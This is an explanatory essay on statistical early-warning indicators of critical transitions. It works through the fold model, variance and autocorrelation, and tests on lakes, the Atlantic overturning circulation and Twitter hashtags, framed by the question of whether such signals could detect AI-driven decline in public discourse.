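# Early-Warning Indicators for AI-Driven Decline in Public Discourse and Collective Knowledge

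## What early-warning indicators measure

An early-warning indicator is a statistic, such as the variance of a series of measurements, whose trend may show that a system is losing its ability to recover from small disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists developed these indicators for systems that can change abruptly after long periods of apparent stability, such as clear lakes that turn turbid, fish stocks that collapse and ocean currents that stop. Detailed models rarely predict where the threshold for such a change lies, because nobody understands the mechanisms well enough. The indicators rely instead on an effect called critical slowing down, which shows up in ordinary monitoring data. As a system nears certain thresholds, it takes longer and longer to return to its usual state after a disturbance.

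*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argued that the same few statistics should change ahead of a shift in a lake, the climate, an epileptic brain or a stock market, largely regardless of the mechanism. This claim that the signals are generic gave the field its ambition. If it is right, it is at least reasonable to try the same statistics on how a society forms its beliefs, now that AI systems recommend and write a growing part of what people read. How reasonable depends a good deal on the kind of decline.

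### What would be declining

Collective epistemics means how well a society produces, shares, checks and corrects beliefs, rather than what any one person knows. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, uses the phrase for how people share and process information and work out what to trust. In *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), Yang, Casper and colleagues write of "humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs", reason well and keep a healthy information environment. They see AI damaging that capacity through persuasion, cognitive offloading (people letting machines think for them) and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on.

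Individual and collective knowledge can move in opposite directions. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix code may learn something, but the public forum where she would once have asked loses a question and answer that others could have read. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a formal model on this split, in which a good decision requires both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of one's own circumstances. The MIT Stone Center's research summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes the bad end point as the gradual disappearance of society's useful general knowledge, because people who rely on AI have less reason to learn and so contribute less.

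*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the fullest list of what might go wrong. It describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual degradation of the systems that form, verify and distribute knowledge. It warns that AI produces plausible text much faster than people can check it, and that impersonation could improve until people struggle to tell what is authentic. Readers who can no longer tell true from false could stop trying. Chatbots could replace human authorities because they are always available and sound expert, and personalised content could leave people with fewer facts in common. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds the risk of "monocultures", in which everyone gathers information and weighs evidence in the same few ways.

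To use an early-warning indicator, an analyst has to pick a state variable, a number that describes the condition of the system, and have some idea of the driver, the slowly changing pressure on it. In a lake, these might be algae density and the inflow of nutrients. For public discourse, the state variable might be the share of false claims on a platform that somebody corrects within a week, and the driver might be the share of questions that people take to a chatbot rather than to each other. Whether the driver would lower or raise the correction rate is open to argument, since Forethought sketches AI tools, such as automatic context notes on misleading posts, that would raise it.

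### Three shapes of decline

Suppose the correction rate does fall. It could do so in at least three ways, and the indicators suit only one of them.

In a gradual, reversible decline, the state follows the conditions. Let x be the state variable and let m measure how favourable conditions are, so m falls as pressure grows. In the equation dx/dt = r(m − x), where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes, the system settles at x = m and returns there at a fixed rate r after any disturbance. If m drops from 1 to 0.5, x follows it down, and x recovers if m does. Because r stays the same throughout the decline, indicators of slowing recovery would stay flat even if x fell almost to nothing, and an analyst would do better to plot x.

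Other declines accumulate irreversibly, as when specialists retire without training successors, or a community closes and its unwritten know-how is lost. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) describes an informational version, in which AI systems influence what people believe and then retrain on what those people write, so distortions can spread, build up and feed back into later outputs. When losses only accumulate, the system has no stable state to return to, so its recovery rate is zero from the start and cannot fall. Here too, the indicators would show either nothing or high values with no trend.

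The remaining case is an abrupt shift with hysteresis, meaning that conditions must improve well past the point of collapse before the old state returns. The standard teaching example is a harvested resource, such as grass under grazing, which Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) use as their test case in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. Solving their model's equation for its steady states shows that biomass declines gradually from 8.9 to 4.8 units as the grazing rate rises from 1 to about 2.604. At that rate the well-stocked state ceases to exist, and biomass collapses to about 0.44 units. Lowering the rate to 2.5 has little effect. The resource regrows only once the rate falls to about 1.79.

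Such a shift needs self-reinforcing feedback, and descriptions of AI-driven decline are ambiguous about whether it is present. Grey and Segerie distinguish "decisive" failures, in which a system crosses a threshold and collapses fast, from "accumulative" ones, and they classify epistemic erosion as accumulative. Taken at face value, that classification would mean early-warning indicators don't apply to it. But Grey and Segerie also describe a loop in which falling trust in fact-checkers makes fact-checking less effective just as people need it more, and a strong enough loop of that kind could produce a tipping point. Determining whether the loop is that strong would take a model or data, because a verbal description isn't enough.

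Early-warning indicators come from the study of abrupt shifts, and Kefi et al. (2013) note that the search for them concentrated on model systems with a catastrophic shift. However, Scheffer and colleagues point out that a system can also respond steeply but smoothly to changing conditions, with no alternative state and no hysteresis, and that the same signals may appear there in a weaker form. A rising indicator is therefore not enough to infer a fold, since the change may be fast but reversible.

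### Slowing down in the simplest model

The standard equation for a tipping point is the fold, which Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, write as

dx/dt = m − x²

Take m to be positive at first. Then x stops changing at two values, √m and −√m. If x is a little above √m, x² is larger than m and x falls back; if it is a little below, x rises. So √m is a stable state. At −√m the opposite happens: once x slips below that value it keeps falling. The lower value marks the edge of the region from which the system can recover. As m declines the stable state and the edge move towards each other, at m = 0 they meet, and for negative m neither exists and x falls without limit. (A real system would land in some other stable state, like the overgrazed field. The equation covers only the neighbourhood of the tipping point and leaves that state out.)

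To find the recovery rate, give the system a small push y away from its stable state, so that x = √m + y, and put this into the equation:

dy/dt = m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y²

When y is small, y² is much smaller, and dropping it leaves dy/dt = −2√m·y. The solution is y(t) = y(0)·exp(−2√m·t), so the disturbance decays exponentially at a rate of 2√m. The decay slows as m approaches 0, an effect called critical slowing down. With m = 1, the rate is 2 and a disturbance loses 86 per cent of its size in one unit of time. With m = 0.01, the rate is 0.2 and the loss is 18 per cent. At m = 0, the disturbance does not decay at all in this approximation.

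Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of m, much of the slowing comes late. When m has covered three quarters of the distance to the tipping point, from 1 to 0.25, the rate has only halved, from 2 to 1. This also affects estimates of when the tipping point will arrive. If m falls by 0.01 a day, the system reaches the tipping point on day 100. An analyst who measures a rate of 2 on day 0 and 1 on day 75, then extends a straight line through them, will expect the rate to reach zero on day 150. The square of the rate equals 4m, which does fall in a straight line, so extrapolating the square gives the correct day. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, describe forecasts that work this way, though they stress how easily the extrapolation breaks down. One reason is that near a different threshold, the Hopf bifurcation, where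 a steady state gives way to oscillation, the rate falls in proportion to m itself, so the analyst has to know which threshold lies ahead.

### What noise adds

Testing recovery directly, by disturbing the system again and again, is impractical for most natural systems, as Scheffer and colleagues say. But weather, chance and news disturb real systems all the time anyway, and the response to those disturbances carries the same information. In the model this means adding random shocks of strength σ to the linear equation. Writing k for the recovery rate 2√m,

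dy = −k·y·dt + σ·dW

where dW stands for white noise, a stream of random shocks each independent of the last. This is the linear approximation on which the main indicators rest. Now suppose an observer records y at intervals of length Δ. Between two records the old deviation shrinks by the factor exp(−kΔ) and some new noise e arrives:

y(next) = exp(−kΔ)·y(now) + e

Between consecutive records, a deviation shrinks to exp(−kΔ) times its previous size before new noise is added, where k is the recovery rate and Δ is the time between records. Because the new noise is unrelated to the old deviation, this factor equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and itself one step earlier. The autocorrelation is near 0 when recovery is fast and rises toward 1 as recovery slows, so each deviation becomes a better predictor of the next.

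The variance follows from a balance. In each interval the old variance V shrinks by the square of the factor, exp(−2kΔ), while the accumulated shocks add σ²(1 − exp(−2kΔ))/(2k). If V is to stay constant, the loss and the gain must match, and solving for V gives

V = σ²/(2k)

If the shocks stay the same size, halving the recovery rate doubles the variance. The table covers four values of m, with records one time unit apart.

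| m | Recovery rate k = 2√m | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance (multiples of σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 2.5 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82 and the variance increases tenfold. The stable state moves from 1 to 0.1, but that movement alone does not indicate that the state is about to vanish.

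These figures depend on the sampling interval. With records ten time units apart, the autocorrelation would rise from practically zero to 0.14, and an observer would see almost no change until very late. Dakos and colleagues therefore recommend intervals shorter than the system's slowest return time. The figures also depend on the timing of the shocks. Scheffer and colleagues assume that shocks arrive once per interval and derive a variance of s²/(1 − a²), where s is the size of the shock and a is the autocorrelation. Under this formula, with s fixed, the same fall in m roughly triples the variance rather than multiplying it by ten.

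Variance and autocorrelation also fail in different ways, which is a good reason to compute both. Variance depends on the strength of the shocks as well as on the recovery rate. If an election campaign doubles the strength of the shocks, the variance quadruples even though recovery has not slowed. Autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the shocks, at least in the model, but it does depend on their pattern. If the shocks come in runs, with several days of bad news in a row, consecutive records resemble each other even if recovery has not slowed.

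A classification theorem explains why a formula from such a simple equation can apply to both lakes and brains. According to Kuehn and colleagues, when a single driver changes and no special symmetry is present, a steady state can lose its stability in only two robust ways, the fold and the Hopf bifurcation. Near a fold, the equations of any smooth system reduce to m − x² plus small corrections, whatever the system consists of. It follows that a system approaching a fold will slow down, but not that a system with rising autocorrelation is approaching a fold. Scheffer and colleagues likewise say that the signals help to judge whether a transition is becoming more likely if there are already reasons to suspect that one is possible.

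### Other indicators

Measured return time is the most direct indicator. Researchers disturb the system slightly, or wait for a shock they can date, and time the recovery. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the disturbance can be very small, so the test need not endanger the system.

Skewness measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. The lopsidedness comes from the y² term, which the linear approximation drops. At m = 0.01, a system 0.1 above its stable state moves back at a speed of 0.03, while one 0.1 below, nearer the edge, moves back at only 0.01. The system therefore spends longer on the side nearer the edge. At m = 1, the two speeds are 0.21 and 0.19, so the asymmetry is small. Skewness can rise or fall before a shift, depending on whether the new state lies above or below the old one.

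Flickering occurs when strong shocks push a system back and forth between two alternative states before it settles in the new one. It is some of the best evidence that a second state exists, but Dakos and colleagues observe that it is not strictly an early warning, because the system has already changed state several times by then.

Spatial correlation is the degree to which neighbours resemble each other at a given moment. It is called network correlation when the units are people or accounts rather than places. In many systems, units copy their neighbours. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of people's attitudes, which shift with those of their peers. The units in such systems tend to move together more as a transition approaches. A snapshot of a network contains many more values than a single point in a time series, so this indicator could in principle give a result sooner. But the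 spatial pattern to expect differs between classes of system.

### From a series of data to a warning

None of these statistics has a universal danger level. Autocorrelation should reach 1 at a fold, but measurement error lowers the estimate, and random shocks usually tip the system before it reaches that point. Analysts therefore look for a trend. They calculate the indicator within a stretch of the series, called a rolling window, then move the window forward one step at a time and recalculate. The results form a new series that shows how the indicator changes over time. Longer windows give steadier estimates, but fewer of them.

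Analysts first detrend the series, which means removing the long-run trend so that only the fluctuations remain. Skipping this step can produce a false warning. For example, if steady growth of 0.05 per step is added to a series of independent random values with a standard deviation of 1, the growth alone contributes a variance of about 2.1 over a window of 100 points. The lag-1 autocorrelation comes out near two thirds, even though the random values are independent. If the growth also speeds up, the autocorrelation rises from window to window, which looks just like a warning. This is a clear risk on a platform whose traffic or membership is changing fast. Removing too much is also a mistake, because a very flexible trend line absorbs the slow fluctuations that the analyst wants to measure.

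Analysts usually summarize an indicator's trend with Kendall's tau. They count the pairs of points in the series in which the later value is higher, subtract the number in which it is lower, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the indicator rose at every step, −1 means it fell at every step, and 0 means it had no overall tendency to rise or fall.

Dakos and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on the grazing model. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the simulated resource collapsed at around step 970. They kept the 970 steps before the collapse, removed the trend with a smooth curve, and used windows of 485 points. The lag-1 autocorrelation rose almost in a straight line, with a tau of 0.911 on the raw series and 0.944 after detrending. The standard deviation also rose, while skewness fell, though less regularly, with a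 tau of −0.475 after detrending. Results are unlikely to be much clearer than this, and the researchers had arranged favorable conditions in advance: hundreds of evenly spaced records, a driver that moved in one direction, and a transition that was certain to come.

A high tau can also arise by chance. Two neighbouring windows of 485 points share 484 of them, so the indicator drifts smoothly even when no transition is approaching, and a smooth drift often yields a large tau. Researchers can test for this by generating artificial series, called surrogates, that resemble the data but contain no approaching transition, and counting how often they produce a tau as large as the real one. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 surrogates from a simple statistical model of their detrended data. The result depends on how the surrogates are built, and Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a trend can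 be statistically significant for reasons unrelated to slowing down.

### The conditions, and the shifts that fall outside them

Everything so far holds only under assumptions that, as Du Plessis and colleagues complain, users of the method do not always state and often cannot check. They list four:

- The shift comes from a slow passage through a bifurcation, a point at which a stable state loses its stability.
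- The noise is simple, typically white, and small enough for the linear approximation to hold.
- There are enough data of good quality, at a high enough frequency, to estimate the recovery rate.
- The system is close enough to the threshold for a standard form such as the fold equation to describe it, and the driver changes slowly and with a consistent trend.

In the fold model, the requirement that noise be small quickly becomes hard to meet as m falls. The distance from the stable state to the edge is 2√m. With σ = 0.1 and m = 1, that distance is 2 and the typical fluctuation is 0.05, a ratio of 40 to 1. At m = 0.01, the distance is 0.2 and the typical fluctuation is 0.16. By then the linear approximation has failed, and an ordinary shock has probably already pushed the system over the edge.

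Estimating autocorrelation also requires a lot of data. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation φ is roughly the square root of (1 − φ²)/n, where n is the number of records in the window. With 50 records, an analyst who compares m = 1 with m = 0.25 sees a difference of 0.23 with an error of about 0.19, and so cannot reliably tell a system that has gone three quarters of the way to its tipping point from one that has not moved. With 500 records, the error falls to 0.06, which is small enough to tell the two apart.

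The driver may stop, reverse or change speed, and any of these would make a forecast that extends the existing trend unreliable. It is unclear whether public discourse meets any of the four conditions.

A system can also shift abruptly without passing through a bifurcation. In *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one simple model of the Earth's temperature to show the other ways a system can tip. One is noise-induced tipping, in which the driver stays constant but one or more random shocks push the system into another stable state. The recovery rate does not change beforehand, so the indicators that depend on it do not change either. An example would be a fabricated scandal that overwhelms an otherwise sound network of fact-checkers.

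Rate-induced tipping happens when the driver changes too fast for the system to follow, even though a stable state exists throughout. To show this with the fold equation, let the stable state and the edge both move upwards at speed v, as they would if conditions kept shifting in one direction. In a frame that moves with them, the system's position z follows dz/dt = (m − v) − z², so the speed has the same effect as reducing m by v. With m = 1, the system has a recovery rate of 2 when conditions are frozen at any moment, so it looks safe. But if v exceeds 1, the system falls behind, the edge overtakes it and it tips. In the temperature model of Fang and colleagues, the critical speed is about 0.175.

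A diagram in *Early warning signals* (2013) shows that rapid shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down only partly overlap, and researchers have begun to collect examples of sudden transitions that no signal preceded. Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that, for systems under fast pressure, a warning requires knowing how the driver will behave in future, not just the current state and its trend.

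## Lakes and the Atlantic circulation: the record in nature

Simulations such as the grazing model usually produce clear warnings before a collapse, but field data do so much less often. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, review results from lakes, reefs, grasslands, forests and fisheries. They find both successes and failures, and a wide gap between detecting that something is changing and predicting what will happen and when. The best success comes from a lake that researchers destabilised on purpose.

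### Peter Lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan are separated by an earthen dike. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to make Peter Lake's food web resemble Paul Lake's. At the start, Peter Lake held mostly small plankton-eating fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, whereas Paul Lake had 200 to 330. The researchers added 12 bass to Peter Lake in July 2008 and 15 more on each of two dates in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 Peter Lake had about 1,280 young bass.

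As the bass multiplied, the small fish became scarcer and gathered in shoals more often. Larger water fleas, which graze on algae, replaced smaller ones, and the amount of algae began to swing up and down. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) and algae.

The team tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, with daily water samples and sensors that took a reading every five minutes. They calculated each day's indicators from the previous 28 days of data. In early July 2009 the recovery rate in Peter Lake dropped close to zero and stayed there for more than three weeks. Lag-1 autocorrelation approached 1 at about the same time, and variance was high for most of that summer. Slow recovery appeared again in 2010 and lasted until late July.

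Paul Lake, the reference lake, had the same weather, so a regional cause should have affected both lakes. Carpenter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary linear processes, which can produce bursts of variance on their own, could explain the chlorophyll data. They rejected that explanation for Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not for Paul Lake (p = 0.184).

The first clear signs of slow recovery appeared about 13 months before the two food webs converged, but almost a year after the first bass were added, when the reorganisation was already under way. Nobody tried to reverse the shift after the signs appeared, so it is unknown whether the warning came in time to be useful.

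Carpenter and colleagues say they created ideal conditions. They applied the pressure slowly, sampled often, and had a model of the lake to predict its response. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement of the results, Carpenter added that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. Researchers repeating the design on public discourse could probably manage the frequent sampling. Finding a control like Paul Lake would be harder, because it would have to be a similar community that follows the same news but has little contact with AI.

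### Nine lakes under ordinary monitoring

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, asked how the indicators perform when nobody has arranged the conditions. They used plankton records from nine lakes, including Kinneret in Israel, Kasumigaura in Japan and Windermere in England. Ecologists often treat any abrupt, lasting change in an ecosystem, which they call a regime shift, as a critical transition. O'Brien and colleagues reserve the second term for shifts through a fold, and list five criteria:

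1. The state changes abruptly.
2. Positive feedback drives the change.
3. The driver itself changed only gradually.
4. The system's states cluster around two or more values.
5. There is hysteresis.

Other mechanisms meet some of these criteria. If nutrient inflow jumps and the algae jump with it, the record shows an abrupt change and two clusters of values even though there is no fold. A steep, continuous response to a gradual driver meets the first four criteria and lacks only hysteresis.

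To classify the lakes, the researchers analysed total phytoplankton (algae and other drifting plants) and total zooplankton separately, giving 18 records. They fitted each record with curves that could include a sudden break, first against time and then against an index of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. They classified a record as a critical transition only if both fits had a matching break and the plankton densities formed two clusters. They also checked whether the two branches of the curve overlapped, meaning that the same environmental conditions had occurred with two different states, as hysteresis implies. None of these steps measures feedback directly, and O'Brien and colleagues call the result a "best guess".

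Four of the 18 records qualified: the zooplankton of Kasumigaura and Monona, and the phytoplankton of Kinneret and Lake Washington. No lake qualified for both groups. Neither group qualified in Lake Mendota, where earlier research had identified a regime shift, but zooplankton did in Lake Monona, where the literature had reported no shift. So even in lakes, which supplied the textbook example of two stable states, whether a critical transition seems to have occurred can depend on the choice of state variable.

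In the test, the researchers mostly followed single genera of plankton. They used 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not, and cut off the 44 before the transition happened. They compared several warning methods, including the rolling window described earlier. An expanding window keeps all past data and adds new records as they arrive. It gives a warning when the indicator rises two standard deviations above its own running average. Multivariate versions of both methods combine many series from the same lake. The last method, EWSNet, is a neural network that its developers trained on simulated transitions.

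A method was correct if it gave a warning for a series in the first group or no warning for one in the second, so guessing would score 0.5. Multivariate expanding windows did best, scoring 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data, but the 95 per cent credible intervals ran from 0.38 to 0.77 and from 0.47 to 0.87, so both include 0.5. Expanding windows on single series scored 0.57 and 0.67. The classical rolling window on single yearly series scored 0.29, and EWSNet scored about 0.41.

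The results behind these averages differ greatly between the two groups of series. The table gives results for two versions of EWSNet, with and without rescaling the data to a common range first, and for eigenMAF, a multivariate indicator that had the best record across both groups.

| Method | Data | Correct before a critical transition | Correct when none was coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | monthly | 0.92 | 0.20 |
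| EWSNet, unscaled | yearly | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| EWSNet, scaled | monthly | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| EWSNet, scaled | yearly | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| eigenMAF | monthly | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| eigenMAF | yearly | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Unscaled EWSNet catches nearly every transition because it gives a warning for most series, whether or not a transition is coming. At its rates on monthly data, it would flag about 40 of the 44 series that were heading for a transition and about 194 of the 242 that were not. Only 17 per cent of those warnings would be correct, compared with 15 per cent if series were picked at random. When the data are rescaled, the same network almost never gives a warning. O'Brien and colleagues note that the unscaled version might still be useful where missing a transition would do far more harm than intervening needlessly. They did not tune the network to each lake, although its developers advise doing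 so.

The other methods also depended heavily on data processing. The researchers tried 16 combinations of ways to remove the trend and the seasons, and each family of methods worked best with a different one. For example, rolling windows on single monthly series did best with a straight-line trend removed, while their multivariate counterparts did best with a smooth curve removed and the seasons left in. For each family, the researchers chose the combination that gave the most correct warnings in the lakes that had transitions. A lake manager could not do that, because she would not yet know which lakes would have transitions. The scores above are therefore close to a best case, and they are still near chance.

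### Why most indicators did no better than chance

The short records are part of the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues cut them off before the transition, which left between 9 and 30 years of data per lake, with a median of 17. A rolling window of half the median length holds eight or nine yearly values. By the error formula given earlier, an autocorrelation of 0.37 estimated from eight values has a standard error of about 0.33, enough to hide the rise of 0.23 in the fold example. Monthly data supply more values, but consecutive months resemble each other and seasonal changes dominate the data.

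Plankton are also difficult to use for early warning. Their numbers vary widely and move in cycles, which can cause false warnings, and removing the seasonal cycle from the data can create artificial patterns when a genus is close to zero for months. Not every genus slows down when the community as a whole is losing stability. O'Brien and colleagues could not know in advance which ones would, so they tested them all. A mathematical model of the food web could identify the informative genera, but few lake managers have one, and the researchers ask whether managers who did would learn anything more from the indicators.

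### A date for the Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. In many models, it collapses abruptly when enough fresh water enters the North Atlantic. There is only one AMOC, so researchers have no control like Paul Lake, and continuous direct measurements go back only to 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a review of the region's circulation, cites an estimate that detecting even a decline takes 29 to 67 years of such measurements, which would mean waiting until some time between 2033 and 2071.

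Indicators of slowing recovery may need even more data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, tested them in a detailed climate model with a steadily increasing supply of fresh water. The indicators provided up to 250 years of warning after about 550 years of monitoring.

Researchers therefore rely on substitutes with longer records, which they call fingerprints of the AMOC. The usual one is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre minus the global average. The gyre is a region of the North Atlantic that the circulation helps to warm. In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported that several fingerprints showed signs of slowing recovery. His method allowed for shocks that become more persistent over time, which would otherwise look like slowing recovery.

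Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the collapse would come. They took monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020 and assumed that the circulation follows the fold equation with random noise. They also assumed that its driver stayed constant until a certain year, estimated as 1924, and has moved towards the threshold at a constant rate since. The best fit put the tipping point in 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. A second method, based on the variance and autocorrelation in moving windows, gave 2057. In an April 2023 preprint, they had given 2057 with an interval from 2034 to 2128.

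Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen obtained this interval by simulating 1,000 series from their fitted model and estimating the date again from each. It therefore reflects how much the date would vary by chance if the model were correct, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would make the true uncertainty larger, and their own check on the fingerprint gives some idea of how much. They had subtracted twice the global temperature change, because the far north warms faster than the world as a whole and because this factor best matched other estimates of the circulation. When they subtracted it only once, as earlier researchers had done, the estimated date moved to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288.

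Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on artificial data with known answers. One set came from a linear system that cannot tip, with an added trend and increasingly persistent noise. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date every time, because it assumes that one exists. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date in about three quarters of cases. Another set came from a simple two-variable model of the AMOC that has a fold but does not follow the standard equation exactly, and the estimated dates were too early. Yet the statistical check that the Ditlevsens had used to support their model gave about as good a result on these data as on the real data, so a good fit does not show that the date is right.

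The choice of temperature data mattered even more. Ship measurements from the 19th century are sparse, and research centres fill the gaps differently. With the Ditlevsens' method and their version of the fingerprint, one data set gave a collapse date in the 2000s, while another gave a date in the 3000s. With other fingerprints, some calculations gave dates after the year 4700 or no collapse at all.

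Gap-filling also affects which indicator to trust. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred variance because detecting a rise in it takes fewer years of data than detecting a rise in autocorrelation. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that gap-filling distorts variance most. Where measurements are scarce, the gap-filling in the Ditlevsens' data set pulls estimates towards the average. This dampens the early fluctuations, so variance appears to grow as coverage improves. Of the data sets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only the Ditlevsens' showed variance rising throughout the period. I find this their most damaging objection because it could explain the signal itself as well as the date.

 

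### Detecting lost stability without a date

Ben-Yami and colleagues, who include Boers, do not reject the warning signals, but they distinguish between detecting that the circulation has become less stable and predicting when it will collapse. Detection needs fewer assumptions and can use several fingerprints and data sets at once. When they allowed for the uncertainty in the data, the fall in the recovery rate remained significant, but the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

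Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no time limit. The claim that the circulation is less stable than it was may well be true, but no future observation would count as a failed prediction. A government deciding how much to spend on preparations needs at least a probability of collapse within a given number of years.

Other researchers have looked for signals specific to the AMOC. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a full collapse in a complex climate model. The classical indicators gave different results for different stretches of the simulation. The researchers proposed tracking the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. *Probability Estimates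 of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used data from the same area to estimate a collapse date, with a mean of 2050 and an 80 per cent range of 2037 to 2064. This is similar to the Ditlevsens' estimate, but the data come partly from ocean models with their own biases, as the paper acknowledges.

The dispute was still open in 2026. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) again reject the dating method in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) report a simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. They treat the Gulf Stream's northward trend in satellite data since 1993 as indirect evidence that the AMOC is weakening now. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*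 describes indicators that are compatible with an approaching tipping point, but also recent research that has found mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. None of the models in the latest international comparison showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change no longer has high confidence in that result.

### Were these critical transitions at all?

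Defenders of the theory can reply that it doesn't apply to many of the failures. If a lake changed because its nutrient supply jumped, or because one extreme year pushed it into a new state, there was no gradual loss of stability to detect. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about earlier tests, which often counted every regime shift as a critical transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that variance and autocorrelation, which usually rise before a transition, can fall if a slowly changing driver narrows the range of states from which a system can recover but doesn't weaken the pull back to its stable state.

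The argument works less well for the nine-lake study. The researchers had already separated the critical transitions from the other shifts, and most indicators still did about as well as chance on the series with critical transitions. A defender of the theory has to say that the classification was wrong or that single genera were the wrong thing to measure. Both are possible. A steep but reversible response looks just like a fold until the driver reverses, and in some of the lakes it may not have reversed far enough to tell the two apart.

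*Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the Atlantic circulation. Some of the collapses in climate models may be temporary responses to the forcing rather than true transitions between two stable states. If so, a date calculated from the fold equation would not correspond to a real threshold.

The defence also weakens the claim that the signals are generic. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that users need to know beforehand whether a critical transition is possible and what would drive it. When users don't know this, the researchers recommend stability measures that don't assume a tipping point. An analyst of public discourse would know less about both questions than a lake ecologist does.

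## Twitter hashtags and vaccine opinion: first tests on social media

Social media can supply a value every hour for years, while lake and ocean researchers are usually short of data. From about 2012, several teams began looking for critical slowing down in blog posts, hashtags and tweets about vaccines. But people often discuss events they know are coming, and this anticipation can produce the same statistics as a system that is losing stability.

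### Holidays on Twitter

Kuehn and colleagues used 476,547,774 tweets from June to December 2009, between 20 and 30 per cent of all tweets posted in those months. They wanted eventually to learn whether warning signs appear online before an uprising such as Egypt's in 2011. But nobody can say exactly when an uprising begins, so they started with Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas, whose dates are known.

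For each hour, they divided the number of uses of #halloween, #thanksgiving or #xmas by the total number of tweets, which corrects for daily ups and downs in traffic. Both variance and lag-1 autocorrelation rose before all three holidays, measured in detrended rolling windows of 50 hours that moved forward five hours at a time.

The researchers also checked how fast the variance grew. If a driver approaches its threshold at a steady speed, the variance should follow

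V = A(t_c − t)^α

where t_c is the date of the event, t is the current time and A is a constant. With the recovery rates given earlier, α is −1/2 near a fold and −1 near a Hopf bifurcation. Some other thresholds also give −1. The fitted exponents were very close to −1 for Halloween and Christmas, but substantially smaller than theory predicts for Thanksgiving. None of the three matched a fold.

These results cannot establish a warning, because the calendar fixed the dates and everyone on Twitter knew them. A hashtag might be used twice an hour in early October and 200 times an hour by the end of the month simply because Halloween is approaching. Its use might swing by 50 per cent either side of the average between day and night, with the rest of the fluctuation being counting noise and total traffic staying constant. At two uses an hour, counting noise would dominate and the lag-1 autocorrelation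 would be about 0.19. At 200 uses an hour, the daily rhythm would dominate, so each hour would resemble the one before and the autocorrelation would be about 0.93. The variance of the hourly count would also grow roughly 2,000-fold, even though the example has no stable state to lose.

Even an exponent of −1 is weak evidence. If interest in a holiday grows in proportion to one over the square root of the time remaining, and daily swings grow in proportion to that interest, the variance grows in proportion to one over the time remaining. Kuehn and colleagues found this pattern for Halloween and Christmas.

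Their other hashtags fit this reading. Use of #michaeljackson jumped when the singer died, with no earlier change in either indicator. Use of #trick also peaked at Halloween, but its indicators rose only very close to the day, and #flu spiked several times without warning. The clearest signals came from hashtags that named a date people were waiting for. Kuehn and colleagues call their work a proof of principle and do not claim to know what kind of transition, if any, produced the pattern.

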